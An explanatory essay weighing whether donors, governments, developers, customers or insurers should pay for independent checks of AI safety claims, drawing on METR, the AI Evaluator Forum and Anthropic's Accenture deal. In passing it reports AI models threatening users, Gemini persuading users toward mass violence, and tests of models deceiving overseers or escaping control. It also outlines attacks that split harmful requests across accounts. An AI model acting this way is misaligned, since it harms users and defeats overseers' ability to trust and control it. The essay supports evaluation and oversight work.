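# Who should pay for independent checks of AI companies' safety claims

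## What is being checked, and who does it now

Companies that build the most capable AI systems test those systems themselves and publish claims about the results, for example that a model gives no meaningful help to someone making a weapon, or that it does not deceive its users. Outside organisations check some of these claims, often with tests much like the companies' own. Funders of AI safety work disagree about whether governments and charitable donors should pay for these checks, because the companies seem to have good reasons to pay for them already.

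A donor with limited money tries not to fund what someone else would have paid for. Grant-makers call what would have happened without a grant the counterfactual. If a company would have run ninety of a hundred planned tests out of its own budget, a donor who pays for all hundred adds only ten tests and leaves the company with spare money for other things. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) applies this reasoning to safety research and warns that funders who ignore what AI companies are likely to do might waste money duplicating the companies' work.

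Evaluations, red-teaming and reliability measurement are all commercially useful to AI companies, so it may seem reasonable to leave this work to them. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a model or its safeguards fail, in order to find weaknesses before others do. Reliability measurement records how often a system does its task correctly and how its failures are distributed. The distribution matters because a diagnostic tool that errs at random is a very different product from one that always errs on the same kind of patient. Microsoft's reputation suffered when an early version of its Bing chatbot threatened users, and buyers of a surgical robot will want to know how often it fails.

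Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Ten dealt with robustness, meaning how well a system copes with unusual or hostile inputs, and nine with safety evaluations. They expected reputation, regulation and the wish for more useful products to keep companies interested in both. They suspected that the robustness count was too low, because companies may not publish defences that would inform attackers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and six American universities. It finds that corporate research increasingly concentrates on model alignment (making models behave as intended) and on testing and evaluation. Paper counts are only a rough proxy for spending, and they don't show how hard the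 tests were to pass.

Based on these numbers, a donor would fund something other than evaluations. Delaney and colleagues name three areas that may progress slowly without outside support: deliberately building small examples of misbehaving models, studying the risks of AI systems that interact, and designing systems to be safe from the start. Evaluations are not on the list, but they argue that it might still be valuable for governments and philanthropists to support them "regardless of how much" the companies do or fund. A company has a motive to write tests that its own models will pass, and an outside firm has a motive to write easy ones if developers prefer to hire firms that do. They make this argument briefly and tentatively. If they are right, the amount companies spend on testing does not settle what a donor should do, because companies cannot supply findings from someone with no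 stake in the result.

### The parts of a safety claim

A safety claim is a statement by an AI developer about what its model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. In an invented but typical example, a developer says, "Our safeguards stop nearly all attempts to get help with making a biological weapon." Nearly every word of that claim depends on a choice the developer made, even though it reads like a measurement.

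Suppose "nearly all" means that 99 attempts in 100 are blocked. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker who made a hundred of them would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Real attempts are not independent. The attacker learns from each refusal, but a developer that monitors its accounts may close the attacker's account after the tenth suspicious request. Readers cannot tell from the headline percentage which of these matters more.

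The results also depend on who makes the attempts. A contractor who spends an afternoon typing blunt questions from a list will produce very different numbers from a microbiologist who works for a month with an expert in tricking models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, acknowledges in its report on third-party assessments that safeguards which block direct requests may fail against indirect ones, and that the results of such testing depend heavily on the testers' skill and creativity. A test that scores one conversation at a time would also miss an attacker who splits a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces and spreads them over several accounts.

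"Help" also needs a definition, because a person or an automated grader decided which answers counted. A test built on questions about pathogens might measure textbook microbiology and give little evidence of whether the model moves anyone closer to a weapon. "Our safeguards" refers to a particular model and its filters on a particular date, and the developer may have changed either since.

Readers of the published claim can see very little of this. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test, whether its conclusions apply in other settings, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Several of these researchers work for organisations that do this kind of checking, and their paper argues for much more of it. System cards, the reports that companies publish alongside new models,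 sometimes mention outside testers without naming them. Some of the secrecy is sensible, because a complete record of successful attacks would show others how to repeat them. Publishing more can therefore solve only part of the problem, and for the rest somebody has to examine the private evidence on the reader's behalf.

### What a check can do

An independent check is a test or review of a safety claim by a body that does not gain or lose from the result. The Frontier Model Forum, whose definition differs slightly, distinguishes three functions of third-party assessment: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

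Confirmation means examining the developer's own test. For the invented claim about biological weapons, an assessor might run the same prompts through the same model with the same scoring and check whether the result is again 99 per cent. The Forum suggests reserving reruns for results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold. It says reruns often reveal small but important faults, such as a bug in the original test or a score that changes greatly with minor changes of wording. An assessor can also review the method without running the model, asking whether the questions measure what they should, or review the whole argument from evidence to conclusion. The Forum's list of common flaws in such arguments, which is frank for an industry document, includes treating a lack of evidence as proof of safety, selecting favourable data, and assuming that attackers will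 not think of simple tricks. Each form of confirmation misses something. A review of methods will not catch a bug that appears only when the test runs, and a review of documents covers the safeguards as the developer designed them, which may differ from how they operate.

The Forum uses "robustness" to mean testing the same claim by a different method that the assessor chooses. The assessor would set aside the developer's prompts and devise new attacks on the safeguards, or use techniques from another field. If several groups using different methods reach the same answer, the claim gains support that no number of reruns could provide, because a rerun repeats any mistake in the test's design. The word "replication" covers both repeating a developer's test and testing the same claim by another method, but the Forum uses it only for exact repeats.

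Supplementation is closer to consultancy. A developer that lacks, say, a toxicology specialist has an outside expert design a test for its internal use. The Forum itself says this is less about evaluating claims than about extending the developer's capacity.

The distinction matters to a donor. A developer that needs a toxicologist will probably hire one, so supplementation falls under the ordinary funding rule. Confirmation and robustness can produce an answer the developer would rather not have, so if the exception applies to anything, it applies to them. The Forum's account won't satisfy someone who distrusts the company's motives, because it leaves most of the control with the Forum's members, who decide when to engage assessors and how deep the assessments go. It even allows company staff to do open-ended testing, provided they are sufficiently independent of the teams whose work they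 test.

Brundage and colleagues report that outside assessors now mostly measure models and seldom verify specific claims, partly because companies' claims are still too vague to verify. An assessor cannot confirm a claim of "nearly all", for example, until the company specifies what is being counted.

### Checkers and payers

In-house teams do most of the testing. At OpenAI, for example, the Preparedness team develops the company's safety tests. Developers have also begun to test each other's systems, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety work, whoever pays. Some are commercial firms, some are nonprofits such as METR (which studies how well models act on their own) and SecureBio (which studies biological risks), and some are university groups such as Princeton's HAL. Governments also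 have their own testing bodies, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

A checker can be a third party without being independent, because it may still stand to gain from pleasing the company it checks. Under an arrangement called "auditee-pays", the company being checked chooses and pays its checker, as companies do with their financial auditors, so the checker has a reason to keep the company as a customer. The benefit need not be money. WFAE's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, quotes a disclosure in which METR acknowledged that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

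Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators outside government get most of their money from philanthropy and payments from developers. They list other possible sources: insurers, business customers in regulated industries, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the whole industry. They recommend none of these, because there is so little evidence on how well each works.

The economic case for outside funding is that published checks are a public good. They benefit people who did not pay for them, so buyers acting alone purchase too few. Suppose a hospital is considering an AI system that reads scans. It could hire a tester to find out whether the maker's reliability figures are accurate, but if the tester publishes the results, other hospitals, the regulator and patients get them for free. Each hospital then has a reason to wait for another to go first. The argument does not extend to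 reports that go only to the developer under a confidentiality agreement, which may still make the product safer but give outsiders no better grounds for trusting the claim.

### From informal pilots to embedded evaluators

The earliest outside tests of leading models were confidential in that way. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 after three years as a researcher, partly because she thought a neutral third party should be developing AI evaluations, TIME reported in March 2024. She founded ARC Evals in 2022 within the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and began testing whether a model could earn money, acquire computing power and copy itself across the internet. The group tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. In December 2023 it became a separate organisation, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research).

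Some people took these tests for audits. An audit here means a third-party review that uses non-public information to compare a company's claims and practices with a standard. METR later said that the tests were informal pilots or research collaborations, not audits, and had provided no meaningful oversight. Its staff had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to tell anyone outside the companies what they found, and nobody had formally expected the results to affect a release decision. They had also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, the testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks) and never had the released version, which had improvements relevant to the abilities under test.

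Practice has advanced since then, though unevenly. The British and American government institutes have tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. METR has reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might commit sabotage. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits at the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance. They estimate that safety evaluators probably employed only a few hundred full-time staff worldwide for work on the most advanced AI as of January 2026. Most had only black-box access, meaning they could send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Few had grey-box access, which is partial access to a model's internal workings or reasoning, or white-box access, which is full access, including to its weights (the numbers set in training that determine what the model does).

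In December 2025 eight organisations, including METR, SecureBio, the research institute RAND and the nonprofit Transluce, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on shared standards. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for an evaluation and includes questions about conflicts of interest. In one resulting disclosure, WFAE reports, SecureBio said that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release, but that it received four. AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty.

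In mid-September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to place embedded evaluators at Anthropic. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was interested in a similar arrangement. On 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document that includes a voluntary pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Accenture is clearly a third party, but its independence is harder to judge because it also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to other firms. The two companies' press releases did not address this possible conflict.

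## The case for checkers paid by people with no stake in the result

Anthropic could learn a good deal from Accenture's evaluators even if they were not independent, because a consultant with a commercial interest in a company can still find bugs. Independence matters more to people outside the company, who have to decide whether to believe its reports without seeing the evidence. People who want donors or governments to pay for checks base their case on this difference. They argue that a developer cannot give outsiders a reason to believe its reports by paying for the tests itself, so in-house testing does not replace an independent check, even if both use the same tests.

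Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that promotes outside auditing of AI companies. He argues in *The Launch of AVERI* that whether AI is an ordinary technology or an unusually dangerous one, "it doesn't make sense for companies to check their ...".

### What a company cannot supply for itself

A developer knows how many tests it ran, which ones failed and what it changed afterwards, while its readers usually know only what it chose to publish. Economists call this asymmetric information. It is harmful mainly because a favourable result helps the developer release a product on time and win customers. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund warns in *The case for independent AI safety funding* that companies may play down catastrophic risks, or overrate their own ability to prevent them, to help sell their products.

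This can happen without anyone lying. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a launch stays on schedule. They also cite research on groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker that supports AI safety researchers outside the big companies, says in *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* that researchers who don't work for a company but hope to may also be slower to criticise it.

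Readers who cannot tell careful developers from careless ones will trust everyone's safety claims less. This hurts careful developers most, because they have spent more on safety and careless rivals can make much the same claims while spending less. Economists call the result adverse selection. Careful developers therefore have some reason to pay for credible checks, so anyone arguing for outside money also has to explain why developers would buy too few checks.

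A published check is a public good, and its benefits extend beyond the developer's customers. A check that stops a dangerous release also protects people who have never used the product and so cannot take their business elsewhere. Suppose a check costs $2 million and is worth $1 million to the developer in extra sales and $100,000 to each of fifty other parties. The total benefit is $6 million, three times the cost, but no single party would gain enough to pay for the check alone.

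Independent checks also benefit competing companies. A company that fears falling behind will hesitate to adopt a slow and costly safety practice unless it can tell that its competitors are doing the same. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), warns that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he proposes that every leading company admit embedded evaluators, who could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether it follows the practices it claims. He expects companies to agree on common standards more easily if outsiders can verify what each of them does. His argument supports outside verification but leaves open who should pay for it.

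The argument that industry will do the work anyway can therefore hold for developing a technique but fail for checking a company's claims with it. Suppose a donor is considering a grant to develop a better automated way of attacking safeguards. A company that wants fewer embarrassing failures will probably develop one itself, and the technique works equally well whoever paid for it. If the grant would instead pay someone to test the company's published claim with that technique, the company may already have run the test many times, but readers still have no result from someone who was free to publish a bad one. The company's money cannot provide that result as long as the company also chooses the tester and controls the report.

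A developer could also make its safety claims credible by promising to compensate anyone harmed by a false claim, or by publishing its tests so that anyone could run them. Both work better for claims about everyday reliability than for claims about rare disasters, because a company may be unable to compensate the victims of a disaster, and it cannot safely publish a working method of getting weapons advice out of its model.

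### How much a confirmation is worth

Invented numbers can illustrate how much difference a check might make. Suppose 300 of 1,000 safety claims are false. The developer reports all the true claims as true, but also 60 per cent of the false ones, perhaps because it rewords or rescores failed tests until they pass. Readers then see 880 claims reported as true, of which 180, or about 20 per cent, are false.

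A checker with no stake in the result confirms 95 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones. Readers who saw only the checker's report would see 665 true claims and 60 false ones confirmed, so a confirmed claim would have an 8 per cent chance of being false. If the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the developer's, the checker would confirm only 36 of the 180 false claims that the developer let through, and a claim confirmed by both would have a 5 per cent chance of being false.

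| What readers have | True claims remaining | False claims remaining | Chance that a remaining claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report from anyone | 700 | 300 | 30% |
| The developer's report | 700 | 180 | 20% |
| The checker's confirmation | 665 | 60 | 8% |
| Both, with unrelated errors | 665 | 36 | 5% |
| Both, with the same flaw in the test | 665 | 60 | 8% |
| Both, where the checker misses everything the developer missed | 665 | 180 | 21% |

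The last two rows show what happens when the errors overlap. Suppose the checker reruns the developer's own test, and 60 of the 300 false claims pass because of a flaw in the test's design. Those 60 pass again, but the checker catches the other 120, which passed only because the developer kept adjusting the test. Even an exact rerun therefore cuts readers' doubt from 20 to 8 per cent. A different method, with different flaws, would cut it to 5 per cent.

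At the other extreme, the checker confirms every false claim that the developer reported as true, perhaps because it uses the same adjusted test or wants another contract. Its confirmation is then worthless. The chance that a confirmed claim is false rises slightly, to 21 per cent, because the checker rejects a few true claims and no false ones.

One formula covers all the combined cases. Let c be the probability that the checker confirms a false claim, given that the developer has reported it as true. If both report a claim as true, the chance that it is false is 0.18c ÷ (0.665 + 0.18c). The 0.18 is the share of claims that are false (30 per cent) times the share of those that the developer reports as true (60 per cent). The 0.665 is the share of claims that are true (70 per cent) times the share of those that the checker confirms (95 per cent). With c at one half, the answer is 12 per cent.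 A checker's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its value, and readers need to know how often it catches the mistakes that the developer has missed or hidden.

The same example shows why more spending on in-house tests might do little for readers. Suppose the developer's test is as accurate on its first run as the checker's. Sixty false claims pass immediately, and the developer adjusts the test until half of the other 240 pass too, which gives the 180. Staff who saw a claim pass on the first run would put the chance that it is false at 8 per cent, while readers of the published report would put it at 20 per cent. If the company buys a much better test, which passes only 15 false claims on the first run, but still adjusts it until half of the rest pass, the staff's estimate falls from 8 per cent to 2, while the readers' estimate falls only from 20 per cent to 18.

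These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that the developer reports 60 per cent of false claims as true. Someone who trusts the developer more would choose a lower figure and get less from the check. Only actual replications can show the real rates. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites empirical work on financial auditing in which dependence on the client biased findings in management's favour. In this example, that bias would mean a higher c.

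The checker's refusals are also valuable. In the case with unrelated errors, it refuses to confirm 144 of the 180 false claims and 35 true ones, so about 80 per cent of the claims it rejects are false. Governments and users would most want to hear about those 144 claims. A developer benefits from confirmations it can show to customers, but loses sales or time when refusals are public. If the developer is the only buyer, it has little reason to pay for a checker that is good at rejecting false claims.

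### What an expected check changes

Independent checks can also influence claims that nobody checks. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers who expect an independent review may invest in stronger safeguards earlier. They do not measure this effect, but the logic is familiar from tax inspection.

Suppose a developer publishes a claim it knows to be false, gaining 1 unit if nobody exposes it and losing 4 units if somebody does. Checkers examine a random fraction p of all claims and catch 80 per cent of the false ones they examine, so they expose any given false claim with probability 0.8p. The developer expects to lose by lying when 0.8p × 4 is greater than 1 − 0.8p, which happens when checkers examine more than 25 per cent of claims.

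If the prospect of a check cut the share of false claims that the developer reports as true from 60 per cent to 20, a claim reported as true would have an 8 per cent chance of being false, even if nobody had checked it. Readers would gain as much as they did from the exact rerun. Fear of exposure cannot prevent mistakes the developer is unaware of, but it gives the developer a reason to look harder before publishing.

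The calculation assumes that the developer cannot predict or choose which claims the checkers will examine, that the checkers will publish what they find, and that exposure will harm the developer. Present arrangements fall well short of this. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers take part voluntarily and have considerable influence over the terms. A developer that expects a bad result can decline the check. It can also make its next claim so vague that no result would count against it, and the prospect of a check would then have left the public less informed. If only some companies accept checks, they take on burdens that their competitors avoid.

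Deterrence also makes checkers hard to judge. A checker that has deterred developers from making false claims will find few faults, but so will a lazy one, so a donor who counts faults will undervalue the checker that deters. To tell the two apart, the donor could have someone plant known errors in a sample of claims and see how many the checker catches.

### Where checking turns into research

The case for outside funding depends on a distinction between checking and safety research, which companies already do a lot of. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a piece of work would still be worth paying for if the developer had already obtained the same result in private. If it would, its value lies in giving outsiders reason to believe the result.

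Replication passes this test easily. When an outside group repeats a developer's evaluation and gets the same answer, the developer may learn almost nothing, but readers gain a second source with different interests. The developer saves little money, because it has already paid for its own evaluation. A donor who funds replication is therefore unlikely to replace money the developer would have spent.

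New methods of measurement are harder to classify. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes a test in which FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused the same request when somebody made it directly. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

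The public finding would have been valuable even if Google had known about the behaviour all along. The method also gave Google a ready-made idea for a new test and a problem to fix. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donors' money, gave FAR.AI's team $500,000 for further manipulation tests, so it has a reason to present the earlier work favourably. It also reports that Google was the only major developer whose published safety framework formally tracked manipulation, so Google might have built such tests before long anyway, while the other companies had shown less interest. A donor funding this kind of work cannot easily pay for the check without also paying for some product development.

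In a *Request for Proposals* that closed in April 2025, the large funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) argued that governments and society at large need "robust, reliable measurements" of what AI can do. It offered to fund harder tests of dangerous abilities, research on how to interpret test results, and better access for third-party evaluators. The British and American government institutes had already used two tests that Open Philanthropy funded earlier, LAB-Bench (biology) and Cybench (cybersecurity), to examine Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

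Some of that money could also have helped developers build more capable models. The call included measuring how well AI systems can do AI research, an ability that, according to the call, companies have strong economic reasons to improve. A company that wants to automate its own research needs a good way to tell whether it is succeeding. The call's third area, access for outsiders, overlaps much less with what companies would buy for themselves. It included methods of verifiably auditing a model, which are mainly meant to let people outside the company trust the results.

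The call also gives a small example of why it matters who runs a test. It cites a score of 25 per cent by OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and says in a note that OpenAI ran the test itself and had access to the problems. This doesn't show that the score was wrong, but a reader would have more confidence in the same score if another tester had obtained it using problems OpenAI had never seen.

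Even METR, the best-known independent evaluator, does both research and checks. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it said its top priority was developing the science of evaluation, ahead of carrying out evaluations. Among the work it advertises to donors in *Why donate?* are two research projects, a study of how long a task AI agents can complete and a trial of whether AI tools speed up experienced programmers. It also advertises something closer to a check, a pilot assessment of whether AI agents could slip out of control inside leading companies, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part.

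The AI Risk Mitigation Fund wants to fund outside researchers "as a check on these labs", because they may feel freer to disagree with a company or to point out irresponsible behaviour. But it lists the inner workings of small models, robustness to attack and alignment theory as neglected subjects, and treats red-teaming and tests for dangerous capabilities as areas that industry money already covers. The fund accepts that companies have a stake in the result, yet it counts their money when deciding whether evaluations are neglected. If verification is a separate product, the fund should have asked who was paying for tests of the companies' claims, as well as how much testing was going on.

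### Which payers qualify

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, says part of its role is to assess companies' arguments about the safety of their models. Barnes writes that these arguments increasingly depend on fine details of training, so METR needs people who could otherwise work for the companies, and has to compete with the companies on pay. This makes good checks expensive. A donor who pays for them may also draw skilled people away from safety research, a loss that does not appear in the grant budget.

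METR depends mainly on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free access to their models. Barnes had earlier said that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of those companies, other than senior decision-makers, as long as the gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses all such gifts. AVERI accepts them from employees below executive level, and Brundage says that no donor provides a majority of its money. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, places more weight on payment for the work. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as they are in established industries.

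The money could even come from the companies, provided they gave up control over it. Koivula and Tlaie call charitable support for evaluators unpredictable and insufficient. They propose that leading developers each pay about 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. On the figures they used in July 2025, that would raise roughly $10 million to $50 million from each company. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, so an evaluator could publish a result that damaged a company without risking its next contract with that company.

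Such a fund needs an administrator that the companies do not control, and keeping one may be hard. Koivula and Tlaie suggest building on the AI Safety Fund, which Frontier Model Forum members and several philanthropies have supported with more than $10 million since October 2023. An outside body, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first. According to the Forum, Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then.

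## The case that developers, customers and insurers will pay

The AI Safety Fund's difficulty in keeping an outside administrator matters less to people who expect safety checks to sell without a special fund. They see a check as a business service, like a financial audit or a crash test. They expect the parties that lose money when an AI system fails to pay to find out how likely failure is. In the strong version of this view, a donor who pays for checks mostly saves money for companies that can afford them. In the milder version, donors pay for the first tests and standards and withdraw once there are enough customers.

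*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* is close to the milder version. It recommends a market-based system supported by public testing tools, accreditation, clear guidelines and brokers who connect evaluators with AI companies, but it keeps a place for tests developed by governments and grant-funded third parties. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, think the skills needed for independent checks already exist. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026), they point to METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, cybersecurity companies and the big audit firms. They say there is no system that "requires and rewards independent evaluation", so even they do not expect the market to grow without help from the law.

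### What each buyer wants to know

Business customers want to know how reliably a system will do their work. Suppose a company processes 200,000 invoices a year and each error costs it $50. It can choose between two AI systems, one of which gets 1 per cent of invoices wrong and the other 2 per cent, but it does not know which is which. The worse system would cost it an extra $100,000 a year, and if the company guesses, it has an even chance of choosing that one. A trustworthy comparison is therefore worth up to $50,000 in the first year alone. The company also has no reason to want a flattering result, because it will bear the losses from any errors, and a tester it hires is under no pressure to please the developer.

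Insurers have an even more direct interest in accuracy. To price a policy, an insurer has to estimate how often a system will fail and how much each failure will cost. If it trusts a lenient checker, it sets the premium too low to cover the claims. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, has built its business on combining AIUC-1, its standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), with audits against that standard and insurance for products that pass. This combination keeps the audits strict only if whoever sets the standard also bears a good part of the losses, because a firm that earned its money from certificates and left others to pay the claims would have less reason to fail anyone.

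Investors want to know whether lawsuits, a scandal or a withdrawn model could destroy the value of their shares. Brundage and colleagues list "more confident investment and deployment" among the possible benefits of audits. The sums at stake are growing, because Anthropic and OpenAI may soon sell shares to the public. But shareholders can lose only what they invested, and they keep the profits from a fast release, so they care more about a likely scandal than an unlikely catastrophe.

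Developers pay for independent checks because they want customers and governments to believe their claims, and because they want to find faults in their own tests. A developer looking for faults wants an honest answer but may prefer to receive it privately.

### Boilers and electrical fires

In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person and injuring several others. According to Koivula and Tlaie, more than twenty entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the first TÜV, one of a family of German organisations that now inspect products ranging from cars to medical devices. Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation, began similarly. Fire insurers were paying for fires started by faulty electrical equipment, and in 1894 they backed William Merrill, an engineer who set up a laboratory in Chicago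 to test such equipment. Manufacturers later paid for the tests themselves because insurers, building inspectors and shops looked for the laboratory's mark.

In both cases, the people who paid for inspections also paid for accidents. A boiler explosion could ruin the factory's owner, and a fire insurer had to pay for the building. Accidents were common enough for inspectors to learn which faults caused them, and a boiler changed little in the year after it passed. The German inspectors also worked for an association of owners, so an individual owner who disliked a finding could not easily switch to a more lenient inspector.

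AI products for business share some of these features. A company that uses an AI system for customer service will soon have a record of thousands of errors. But nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted biological attacks, and a developer can change its model or its filters overnight. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) considers the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe, though it thinks evaluations encourage companies to make more effort. So an insurer that wanted to copy Merrill's laboratory would have trouble deciding what should earn the mark.

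### Who is buying in 2026

Vals AI, a for-profit company that measures how well models perform tasks in particular industries, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the company grew from eight employees to about thirty during the year. The round reflects what investors think customers will pay, and they may be wrong. In the same month, the donor-funded METR announced commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Donors thus promised more to one nonprofit than investors put into Vals AI's round, even though the market was supposed to be taking over from donors.

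Developers already pay for some checks. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside tests of GPT-5's ability to act on its own over long periods, deceive its overseers, help plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors money or free use of its models, though some decline, and promises that payment never depends on the result. Many of the harms these abilities could cause would fall mainly on people who are not OpenAI's customers, so developers evidently pay for more testing than narrow self-interest would explain.

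OpenAI's promise covers the current payment but not the next contract. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor with an unfavourable report might ask, "Is my business going to dry up?"

Some of the strongest demand is for help with engineering. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire, which sells tools for examining what happens inside a model, will produce findings primarily for OpenAI's researchers and publish some of them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI had earlier explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information relayed in ITHome's *OpenAI and Goodfire Reach AI Safety Partnership* (2026). Goodfire's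 managers thought it might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold to several developers. Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025. Donors have little reason to subsidise work that developers value this highly. But this work is mostly what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation, and it does not give the public an independent verdict on a claim.

### Accenture and the open letter

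Anthropic has made a much larger commitment to paid evaluation. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test and red-team Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic cited the "importance and urgency" of the work, but said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

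The two firms already had a business partnership. In December, Anthropic (2025) announced that they were forming the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, with a consulting practice built around Claude, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on it. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Faculty publicly reported a serious fault in Claude, its colleagues elsewhere in Accenture would find Claude-based projects harder to sell.

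Accenture's size could be a partial defence, because it has many other clients and a reputation to protect with them, whereas a small evaluator might not survive losing one large customer. The agreement is also non-exclusive. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that Accenture will work with other developers and that Anthropic plans to add more evaluators, including nonprofits that would use their own funds. Having several evaluators with different payers would make it easier to notice if one was lenient. But Arthur Andersen was also a large firm with many clients. Koivula and Tlaie cite it as the standard warning against double relationships, because it earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing Enron's accounts.

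On the day of Anthropic's announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They argue that organisations supplying embedded evaluators should not belong to leading AI companies or answer to them, and "should not have other significant commercial business with them". The letter does not mention Accenture, but Accenture appears to fail this condition, since a joint business group and 30,000 trained staff are hard to call insignificant.

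The signatories do not object to developers paying evaluators, but they rule out payment that depends on the findings. They also want funding arrangements that assure evaluators of continued support after an unflattering report. An evaluator that took a fee from Anthropic and did no other business with it could meet their conditions. Two signatories sell related services. Rayan Krishnan is chief executive of Vals AI and Rajiv Dattani is a co-founder of AIUC, though both signed in a personal capacity. Their support suggests that commercial evaluators can accept the rule, but the rule would also help them by excluding a much larger competitor.

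Neither Anthropic nor Accenture appears to have directly addressed the condition on other business. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, said that "independence and transparency are critical" because evaluators are useful only if people trust their reports. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. A new firm would therefore have three reasons to be careful about what it writes if Anthropic pays it directly, can withhold approval of its reports, and supplies products that it sells.

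### Demand from laws and pledges

Governments can create demand for evaluators by requiring checks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for independent outside assessments in specified circumstances. The developer still finds and appoints a qualified evaluator, so in practice it probably pays for the assessment too. If it searches early and finds nobody suitable, it may go ahead without an outside assessment.

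Fathom's proposal, introduced in June 2025, would give governments more control over who can sell these checks. A government would license private "independent verification organisations" and authorise them to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Freedman told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on AI companies for revenue would have an incentive to "start rubber-stamping stuff". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two related bills in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bills, OpenAI on the day of the signing. Connecticut and Virginia have taken similar steps.

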